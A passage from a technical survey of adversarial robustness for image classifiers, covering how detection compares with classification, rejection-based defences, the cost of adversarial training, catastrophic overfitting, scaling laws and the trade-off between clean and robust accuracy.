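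A 2019 anomaly detector for CIFAR-10 had an even higher claimed accuracy, 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best result was 30%. The table shows some of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, with the designers' claims as lower bounds.

| Detector | Data and budget | Claimed robust accuracy with refusal | Best classifier at half the budget |
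|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Anomaly detector, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
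| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known, though none of the papers reported such a breakthrough. The margins ranged from 2 to 74 percentage points. A margin of 2 or 4 points would be a small advance, but most were above 10. The 74-point margin comes from a claim to detect changes of up to 8.9 in ℓ2 distance, which cannot be right. That is well above the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8. The detector would have to accept that image as an unaltered 8 but reject it as an altered 3.

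Most of these detectors' designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. This is fair when a detector is presented as a general defence, though somewhat unfair to designers who claimed only to catch particular attacks.

The check can expose implausible claims, but a claim that passes may still be false. *The Odds are Odd* passed comfortably, with 66% against 79%, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already completely defeated its defence in 2020.

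### Should a slow classifier be surprising?

The theorem only yields a classifier that is too slow to use, and such classifiers may be easy to obtain. Most researchers already believe that robust classification is possible in principle, because people can do it, so the existence of a robust classifier would not surprise them.

Tramèr's answer depends on the difference between data and computation. The construction uses the trained detector unchanged, so the resulting classifier is slow but needs no more training data. Current evidence suggests that data is the scarcer resource. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the failure is in generalising to new images. The constructed classifier also does all its extra computation when it labels an input, and nobody has shown how to turn that much computation at that stage into robustness. Diffusion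 purifiers use extra computation on each input, but adaptive attacks have lowered their reported robustness.

This is a judgement about known methods, not part of the proof. It gives reason to doubt an extraordinary detection claim, but the designers can still address that doubt by showing that the detector withstands strong adaptive attacks.

Certified defences allow a different comparison because their figures are proven. The table compares a 2020 certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues with a 2021 certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10.

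| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The efficient detector is nearly as accurate as the slow one that could be built from the classifier using the converse. Tramèr takes this as support for the view that, with current methods, letting a model refuse inputs about doubles the perturbation budget it can withstand, but two pairs of figures are weak evidence. He also notes that the comparison means less for certified defences, because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification. A program could check every perturbation in the budget.

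### How much is a doubled budget worth?

Tramèr's conclusion that a refusal option helps robustness little, if at all, seems too strong if the attacker's budget stays the same. The best classifier without extra data reached 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, so the converse gives a slow detector with 79% at 8/255. The best robust accuracy without refusal at 8/255 was 66.6% in the comparison in *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Refusal would therefore add about 12 points, but the detector would need an impractical search and its clean accuracy would be only 79%.

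This gain also depends on the assumption that refusing an altered input does no harm. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object to that assumption in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. They tested CCAT, a training method for classifiers that refuse when unsure, on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4. It refused only 1.82% of clean images and had 75.50% robust accuracy with detection. Yet for 99.30% of the images, a change of 0.02 or less was enough to make it refuse. An attacker could therefore use almost invisible changes to stop the system from working.

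Chen and colleagues therefore count a refusal as an error if the perturbation is small, up to a fraction α of the budget, and as free if it is larger. At α = 0 only refusals of clean inputs count, as in Tramèr's definition, and at α = 1 every refusal counts, as for an elimination defence. They analyse a system with two classes that refuses any input within a margin δ′ of the classifier's boundary, where δ′ is also a fraction of the budget. Its error is at most the robust risk of the underlying classifier at distance

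max{(α + δ′)ε, (1 − δ′)ε}.

The two terms correspond to two ways of attacking the system. With a budget of 8 levels and a margin of 3, an attacker who wants a wrong label accepted must push the input 3 levels past the boundary, so the original must lie within 5 levels of it. If refusing an input perturbed by at most 2 levels also counts as an error, an attacker can instead cause a refusal by moving the input 2 levels into the margin, which again requires an original within 5 levels of the boundary. Choosing the margin that balances the two terms gives a distance of (1 + α)ε/2.

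| Refusals count as errors up to | Best margin | The classifier must be robust at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 levels (clean inputs only) | 4 levels | 4 levels |
| 2 levels | 3 levels | 5 levels |
| 4 levels | 2 levels | 6 levels |
| 8 levels | 0 levels | 8 levels |

The top row matches Tramèr's factor of two. The advantage shrinks steadily as the system has to answer more of the small perturbations, and disappears when it has to answer all of them. Chen and colleagues prove that no system can beat the bound on every data distribution, though one may do better on a particular distribution. They also built a practical defence on this idea, combining adversarial training with a rule that refuses inputs when the predictions are inconsistent. Under strong adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the combined loss from errors and refusals by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

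Palumbo and colleagues used Tramèr's converse to design a defence. Their defender can examine the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering, and may also refuse to answer. In theory, if seeing the batch alone protects against perturbations of a given size, adding refusal protects against perturbations three times as large. However, the method may fail to find a classifier that satisfies the theorem's conditions, in which case the guarantee does not apply. An efficient version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with the 66.6% mentioned above. Because this version adds both batch access and refusal, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from refusal.

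### Where the theorem does not apply

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual definition of an adversarial patch, which lets an attacker change one region of the image arbitrarily, does not provide one. Suppose the size of a change is the number of pixels in the smallest square that contains it. A 5-by-5 patch in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image then has size 25, and so does a second one in the bottom right corner. The triangle inequality would limit the two together to a size of 50, but the smallest square containing both is the entire image, which has 1,024 pixels. A search around a patched image can therefore find an input that no single permitted patch could have produced, and even a good patch detector is not guaranteed to handle that input correctly.

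Attacks that work in only one direction cause a similar problem. The malware writers in Biggio and colleagues' study could add keywords to a PDF but not remove any, so they could not turn the altered file back into the original.

Limits on accuracy or data that apply to every classifier, however slow, carry over to detectors with an adjusted perturbation budget. The larger gap in Tramèr's theorem is that limits on computing time don't carry over. Researchers have constructed artificial data on which learning a robust classifier is possible but would take far too long, and the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector for the same data. An efficient version of the theorem would close this gap, but Tramèr considers one implausible, at least with his construction.

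### Detection and mitigation as a cryptographic game

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, approach the comparison without any limit on the size of the perturbation. They define a game in three rounds. A trainer learns a model f and gives it to the attacker, possibly keeping some information private. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs. The defender then responds, and what the defender must provide depends on the type of defence:

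- In defence by detection, the defender flags the batch or lets it pass. If it passes, f must have answered nearly all of the batch correctly.
- In defence by mitigation, the defender may also replace f's answers with new ones. If the defender doesn't flag the batch, nearly all of the new answers must be correct.

Both kinds of defence must start with an accurate f and must rarely flag ordinary batches.

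For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns the classifier f's answers together with its flag. A mitigator becomes a detector if it compares its answers with f's and flags the batch when too many differ. This comparison works because each input has only one correct label, so the answers must differ wherever f is wrong and the mitigator is right.

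These conversions are fast, whereas Tramèr's need an intractable search. Gluch and Goldwasser answer a different question, though, so they do not remove the main weakness of his theorem. Their mitigator may refuse to answer, so it never has to find a label for an input that the detector rejected, which is the computationally hard step in Tramèr's construction. Both of their defences meet only the detection condition. It is still unknown whether an efficient detector can be turned into an efficient classifier that always answers.

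The equivalence fails for generative tasks, where an input can have many correct outputs. Two correct outputs usually differ, so a disagreement between f and the mitigator no longer shows that f is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task on which mitigation is possible and detection is not.

Each input in this task has a difficulty level k, and a correct output must itself be a valid input of level at least k + ⌊√k⌋. An input of level k contains a proof that its maker had k different digital signatures. Each readable training example supplies one signature, so a model trained on K examples can answer only up to a level of roughly K. The attacker gives the model an easy input, then feeds each output back in as the next input until the model fails. With 10,000 training examples, this takes at most a few hundred rounds.

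The attacker then encrypts the input that the model could not answer. Half of the ordinary inputs in this task are also encrypted, in a form that lets a model compute on them without decrypting them. A detector can't distinguish the hard encrypted input from an easy one, so it cannot flag the attack more often than it flags ordinary inputs. The mitigator doesn't have to distinguish them, because it builds a slightly stronger model that can answer anything the attacker was able to produce. To build this model, it draws a number of new examples proportional to √K and combines their signatures with those the trainer kept private. This mitigator never refuses an input, so its mitigation is elimination in the strict sense.

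The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist. The first is identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which permits computation on encrypted data and ties keys to identities. The second is a zk-SNARK, a short proof that anyone can check and that reveals nothing about the evidence behind it. The third is a signature scheme in which nobody without the secret key can produce a new signature, even for a message that already has one. The proof also assumes that the attacker has fewer examples than the trainer and no access to the private signatures.

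The result reverses the usual intuition, because in this task answering correctly is possible but detecting the attack is not. It doesn't contradict Tramèr, who considers tasks with one correct label and perturbations of limited size. It also gives little reason to expect the same of ordinary generative tasks, because Gluch and Goldwasser designed this task to produce that gap.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) gives a less contrived example, a way to remove the effect of backdoors, which are hidden faults planted by a malicious trainer, without detecting them. As Gluch and Goldwasser explain, the method works for regression tasks in which the true function is linear or a low-degree polynomial. Image classes don't follow such simple rules. If g is linear, then g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r) for any r, so a defender who doesn't trust a model's answer at x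 can instead query it at two random-looking points and subtract, without learning whether x would have triggered the backdoor.

### Choosing between adversarial training and detection

The choice between detection and adversarial training depends more on how much harm a refusal does than on any general difference in difficulty. If refusing an input does as much harm as mislabelling it, allowing refusals offers no advantage, and adversarial training addresses the task directly. If refusals do little harm, allowing them can up to double the perturbation budget a defence can withstand under Tramèr's definition, though the gain is smaller if the system must still answer slightly altered inputs.

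Adversarial training is still worth using when refusing an input does little harm. The converse construction turns an already robust classifier into a detector, and Chen and colleagues' practical defence also begins with adversarial training. Of the detectors that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020, only one kept substantial robustness, and it too had used adversarial training. For a system that faces adaptive attackers, the evidence better supports an adversarially trained model that may refuse inputs than an ordinary model behind a detector.

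By the halving rule and the best scores in Bunzel's comparison, a stand-alone detector with a claimed robust accuracy above 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, or above 62.12% on ImageNet at 8/255, would imply a record-breaking classifier. The detector's designers should have to show that it withstands attacks built specifically to defeat it.

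## How much computation does adversarial training take?

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because it generates attacks throughout training. Each step of a PGD attack needs a gradient, which takes a forward pass to compute the network's scores and a backward pass to work back from the loss to the gradient. Ordinary training makes one such pair of passes per batch, to update the weights. An attack with K steps adds K more pairs, so adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training for Free!* That is 2 times for one-step training, 8 times for K = 7 and 11 times for K = 10. They cite a robust ImageNet model whose designers used 30-step attacks, which take 31 times the ordinary computation, and trained it on 128 graphics processors.

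Measured training time is roughly proportional to the number of pairs of forward and backward passes per batch. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report that a CIFAR-10 epoch on a single graphics processor took about 13 seconds with one pair per batch, 25 seconds with two and 105 seconds with eight.

Counting arithmetic operations gives a slightly lower figure, because an attack step can skip computing the gradient for the weights, which is about half the work of a full backward pass. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) makes this count for TRADES training with ten attack steps, using one forward pass as the unit.

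| Part of one training step | Ordinary training | TRADES, 10 attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction for the attack to compare with | 0 | 1 |
| Attack steps | 0 | 20 |
| Forward passes for the loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

TRADES training therefore costs 9 times as much as ordinary training, not 11.

This multiplier applies to a training run that is already larger, because bigger networks and longer training improve robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues replaced a 50-layer network with a 152-layer one on ImageNet, training took 2.4 times as long, and accuracy against 100-step PGD rose from 31.8% to 36.0%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network processed 500 million images in training, the same number as in 10,000 passes through the original training set.

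### Reusing the backward pass

A single backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image together. PGD training uses only one of the two at a time. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training uses both:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed batch.
2. Update the weights to lower the loss, and move every colour value by ε to raise it, clipping the total change to the budget.
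3. Repeat with the same batch, m times in all.
4. Move to the next batch, keeping the last perturbation as the starting point.

The perturbation gets m updates per batch, as in a multi-step attack, but the weights change between updates. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shafahi and colleagues measured these results for a wide 32-layer network:

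| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against 20-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 minutes |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 minutes |

Free training matched PGD training in about a seventh of the time, but it did less well on ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, it reached 31.8% accuracy against 100-step PGD, compared with 36.3% for training with a two-step PGD attack, which took about three and a half times as long. Free training also repeats each batch, so the network sees less variety from one training step to the next. Even without any attack, repeating each batch many times lowered clean accuracy.

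### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbations did not start at zero. They changed only the starting point and step size of FGSM training. For a budget of 8 levels, their method starts from a random offset, as PGD training does, but takes a single step of 10 levels before clipping. For example, an offset of −5 becomes +5 if the gradient is positive. Each batch needs two forward and two backward passes, so an epoch takes twice as much computation as in ordinary training, but the network needs far fewer epochs than with free training.

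The paper reports training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with more than 80 hours for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training. Most of that difference comes from two changes unrelated to the attack. Wong and colleagues used a learning rate that rises and then falls, which shortens training, and half-precision arithmetic, which speeds up each step. With the same changes, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. The table compares all three methods on equal terms, with accuracy measured against 50-step PGD from ten starting points.

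| Method | Time to reach 45% | Robust accuracy in a longer run | Time for the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 17.5 minutes | 50.69% | 68.8 minutes |
| Free, m = 8 | 17.4 minutes | 46.18% | 20.9 minutes |
| Fast, random start | 6.3 minutes | 46.06% | 12.2 minutes |

The one-step method reaches a modest accuracy target nearly three times as fast as PGD training, but PGD training reaches an accuracy about 4.6 points higher when it runs for longer. On ImageNet at 2/255, fast training reached 43.4% accuracy in 12 hours, while free training took 52 hours to reach about the same accuracy, or 39 hours with half-precision arithmetic.

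The history of FGSM training gives reason to suspect gradient masking, so Wong and colleagues checked for it on MNIST, using networks small enough for exact verification. They proved that the network trained with one-step attacks classifies 96.8% of test images correctly under any perturbation within a budget of 0.1, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained network. These results rule out gradient masking for these networks, but larger ones are beyond exact verification.

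### Catastrophic overfitting

In one-step training, accuracy against multi-step attacks can suddenly drop to almost zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a run in which accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The result is the same gradient masking that Mądry and colleagues had found in their FGSM-trained network.

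Wong and colleagues proposed that the random start prevents the collapse by varying the perturbations, so that the network doesn't see only changes of exactly +ε or −ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to ±ε. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety isn't essential. Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbations smaller. With a budget ε and a step of size s, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a colour value is at most about

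√(ε²/3 + s²/2 − s³/(6ε)).

For ε = 8 and s = 10, this is about 7.1 levels, whereas plain FGSM always moves 8. The loss is closer to linear over shorter distances, so a single step is more accurate. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7 levels and no randomness reached 45.35%, almost as high as the 45.60% reached with the random start.

The random start prevents the collapse only at smaller perturbation budgets. With Wong and colleagues' recommended step size, it worked up to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace the collapse to the loss function becoming less linear around each image. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and it dropped sharply when the network collapsed.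 Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the two gradients point in different directions.

Later studies describe other signs of the same collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that, even before the collapse, FGSM lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it, and adds a penalty that takes little compute to discourage this. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsing network loses nearly all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, with the network overfitting to the training perturbation as if it were a trigger. The breakdown of local linearity is the most direct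 explanation of why the one-step attack stops working, since FGSM depends on that linearity. The other findings are compatible with this explanation, but they don't show which change comes first.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examines why training doesn't recover from catastrophic overfitting. He saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Between two successive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. On this account, training doesn't recover because returning to the robust weights would barely reduce the loss.

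The flatness may be partly due to the choice of loss. Pan's training uses strong label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class to only 0.64. With ten classes, the loss can't fall below about 1.44, and uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.30, so a 7.5% change covers a fair part of the range between them.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when accuracy against PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. In healthy runs the drop never exceeded 6.5 points, while in the first bad epoch of a collapse it was always at least 9.6. He applied the reset to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the scores for clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset. None of the four runs with it collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. In one run, raising the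 threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch and reduced final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%. Pan calculates that, with only four successful runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

### What the savings amount to

*SORA* (2026), a paper on fast training, groups many of the proposed remedies into adding randomness, adapting the step size and adding penalties to the loss. Comparing them used to be difficult because designers used different networks and schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods with the same network, schedule and data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs:

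| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| Fast, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 33 minutes |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

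FGSM training avoids a score of zero here because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images. They used averaged weights for the fast methods too, so the fair comparison is with the last row.

LIET, a one-step method from 2025 that removes label information during training, comes within half a point of PGD training in 37% of the time. Pan and Yao helped design LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful, but they have published their code. GradAlign loses most of the time saving, and on a harder set of small ImageNet images it took longer than PGD training, about 10 hours compared with 8. Using the random start alone was also unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. A designer who uses one-step training in 2026 can expect to save roughly half to two thirds of the time, but has to keep testing the network with a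 multi-step attack during training.

### How far does more computation go?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked what would happen if designers simply spent more. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss with

L = A/Nᵖ + B/D^q + E.

The first term shrinks as N, the number of weights, grows, and the second shrinks as D, the number of training images, grows. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Better synthetic images lower E, from about 0.56 for one of the best image generators in the study to an estimated 0.48 for perfect images.

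For a fixed amount of computation C, the formula gives a best network size N that grows roughly as C^0.48 and a best amount of data D that grows roughly as C^0.52. With 100 times the computation, the network should therefore be about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many images. Earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their data. With the same training computation as the previous record, a network with less than a third as many weights scored about one point higher, 71.59% under AutoAttack. The largest run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and reached 73.71%, about 3 points above earlier work, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Bunzel's 2026 comparison lists 75.28% for a network modified after adversarial training.

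The fitted curve rises slowly and levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. That estimate extends the curve to about a billion times the computation of their largest run, so the exact figure is unreliable. The conclusion that scaling alone is impractical is much better supported, because it depends only on the slow growth they measured directly.

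Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether people do better. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. If people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the projected ceiling. With help from GPT-4's answers, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original class, and some seemed to show a different one. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

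Three colleagues are a very small sample, so the close match between the human score and the ceiling could be a coincidence. The altered images are stronger evidence. A perturbation of up to 8/255 is supposed to leave the true label unchanged, but on images this small it sometimes changes it, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Part of the remaining gap on this benchmark is therefore due to a fault in the test. The 73.71% may also be slightly too high, since Pan and Yao cite evidence that training on huge synthetic datasets can inflate scores if the generated images resemble the test images too closely.

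Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these laws to other tasks but doesn't re-estimate the CIFAR-10 ceiling. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that the robustness of models that search for relevant texts followed a smooth law in model and data size only after adversarial training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained spam classifiers built on language models until a strong attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The computation required grew as N^0.60, more slowly than the computation used for the models' original training. It fell from about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This is more encouraging than the result for images, though it concerns one narrow task and a fixed target.

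*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in model size, largely regardless of how the model was trained. It averages attack success over random changes, masks and corrupted images, but doesn't include attacks that search for the worst perturbation.

### Paying once or paying on every input

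Adversarial training adds no computation once the model is in use, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out, because the result is an ordinary network that classifies each input once. Smoothing, purification and many detectors add computation for every input, whether or not anyone is attacking.

The operation counts for TRADES allow a rough comparison. Ordinary training costs 3 forward passes per training image and TRADES training costs 27, so the extra cost of training on D images is 24D forward passes. If a run-time defence adds r forward passes per input, the two cost the same after

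24D / r inputs.

The table is based on the assumptions that the network is the same size in both cases, that the run-time defence takes no computation to train, and that each step of a purifier takes as much computation as one run of the classifier. The 5 million training images correspond to 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, and the 500 million to Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run.

| Run-time defence | Extra passes per input | Break-even, 5 million training images | Break-even, 500 million training images |
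|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing with two altered copies | 2 | 60 million inputs | 6 billion inputs |
| Detector that switches off random units 30 times | 30 | 4 million inputs | 400 million inputs |
| Diffusion purifier with 44 steps | 44 | 2.7 million inputs | 273 million inputs |
| Detector that uses 1,000 noisy copies | 1,000 | 120,000 inputs | 12 million inputs |

A service that classifies 100 images a second would reach 4 million inputs in about 11 hours and 400 million in about 46 days. Adversarial training therefore usually takes less total computation for a busy service than all but the lightest detectors. A run-time defence takes less if the model handles only a few thousand inputs before its owner replaces it. Each retraining also repeats the computation of adversarial training.

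The assumption of equal size favours adversarial training. If the robust network needs ten times as much computation to run, training it with 5 million images takes 1,350 million passes of the small network, compared with 15 million for ordinary training. Each input takes 10 passes, against 31 for the small network with the 30-pass detector, so the robust network breaks even after about 64 million inputs instead of 4 million. It never breaks even against feature squeezing, which needs only 3 passes per input in total. A designer can reduce the computation per input by training a smaller network for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that using a network half the best size adds only about 10% to the training computation for the same loss.

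These figures don't measure how well each defence protects a model. An adaptive attack defeated the detector that switches off random units, so choosing it to save computation would be a mistake against a capable attacker. Computation at run time can also add to the robustness that training provides. In tests with attacks on models that handle both images and text, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation per input can greatly improve robustness if training has given the model the means to use it.

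## What does adversarial training cost in accuracy and data?

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training, usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on unaltered images, and needs far more training images to work well. Training on more images recovers part of the lost accuracy.

### How much clean accuracy is lost?

The loss in accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained one CIFAR-10 network design with PGD at several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each network at its training budget.

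| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

They also tried leaving half of each batch unaltered. At 8/255 this raised clean accuracy to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

Later networks lose much less accuracy. RobustBench lists an ordinary wide network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues' best robust network, from 2024, reaches 93.68%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy at 8/255, by their own measurement, for a vision transformer. This type of network processes an image as a set of patches. But these robust networks learned from tens or hundreds of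 millions of generated images, and they are still less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on the same test.

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones in two ways. The first column below gives the average gap between a robust model and an ordinary model of exactly the same design, where one exists. The second gives the average gap between the ten most robust models and the best ordinary model of any design.

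| Test and budget | Gap to the same design | Top ten's gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.0 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |

The second column mixes the accuracy lost to robustness with the effects of differences in design and training data. The first column measures that loss better, but probably understates it on ImageNet, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from older training recipes, while many robust models use newer ones. One robust ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, probably mostly because of the counterpart's old recipe. Still, the average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

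RobustBench has also revised the top CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's comparison. An attack that uses a smooth approximation to get around the MeanSparse step lowers that model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so the apparent gain was gradient masking.

Lowering clean accuracy doesn't always improve robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that when ReBAT used a larger perturbation budget, such as 10/255, in the later part of training, clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%. In TRADES, a higher β gives more weight to robustness, but Wu and colleagues found that raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and slightly lowered robust accuracy too.

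### The argument that the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that on some data no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, however much data or computation it has. Their example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

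With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. To achieve high clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely on the weak features and largely ignore the strong one.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03. Their average then points to the wrong class about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

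The theorem covers every classifier between these two. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most

δp / (1 − p).

On clean data, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones on about 5% of inputs, and the weak ones are nearly always right when this happens. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on 1% of inputs, so even if all its errors occur in these disagreements, it follows the strong feature in at most one disagreement in five. Under attack, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong on 95% of inputs. The classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, or 19% of all inputs. On the remaining 5%, every feature indicates the wrong class.

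| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

Gaining the last four points of clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 76 points. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, on such data, a standard linear method trained in the ordinary way reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. When the same method is trained adversarially, it drops the weak features, and its clean and robust accuracy both equal p.

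The same pattern appears in linear classifiers trained to separate real images of handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to any pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget. Training ordinary classifiers on more of the weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This is good evidence that weak, reversible features exist in real data and that classifiers use them, but it doesn't settle whether an accurate classifier has to use them.

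### Do real images behave like the example?

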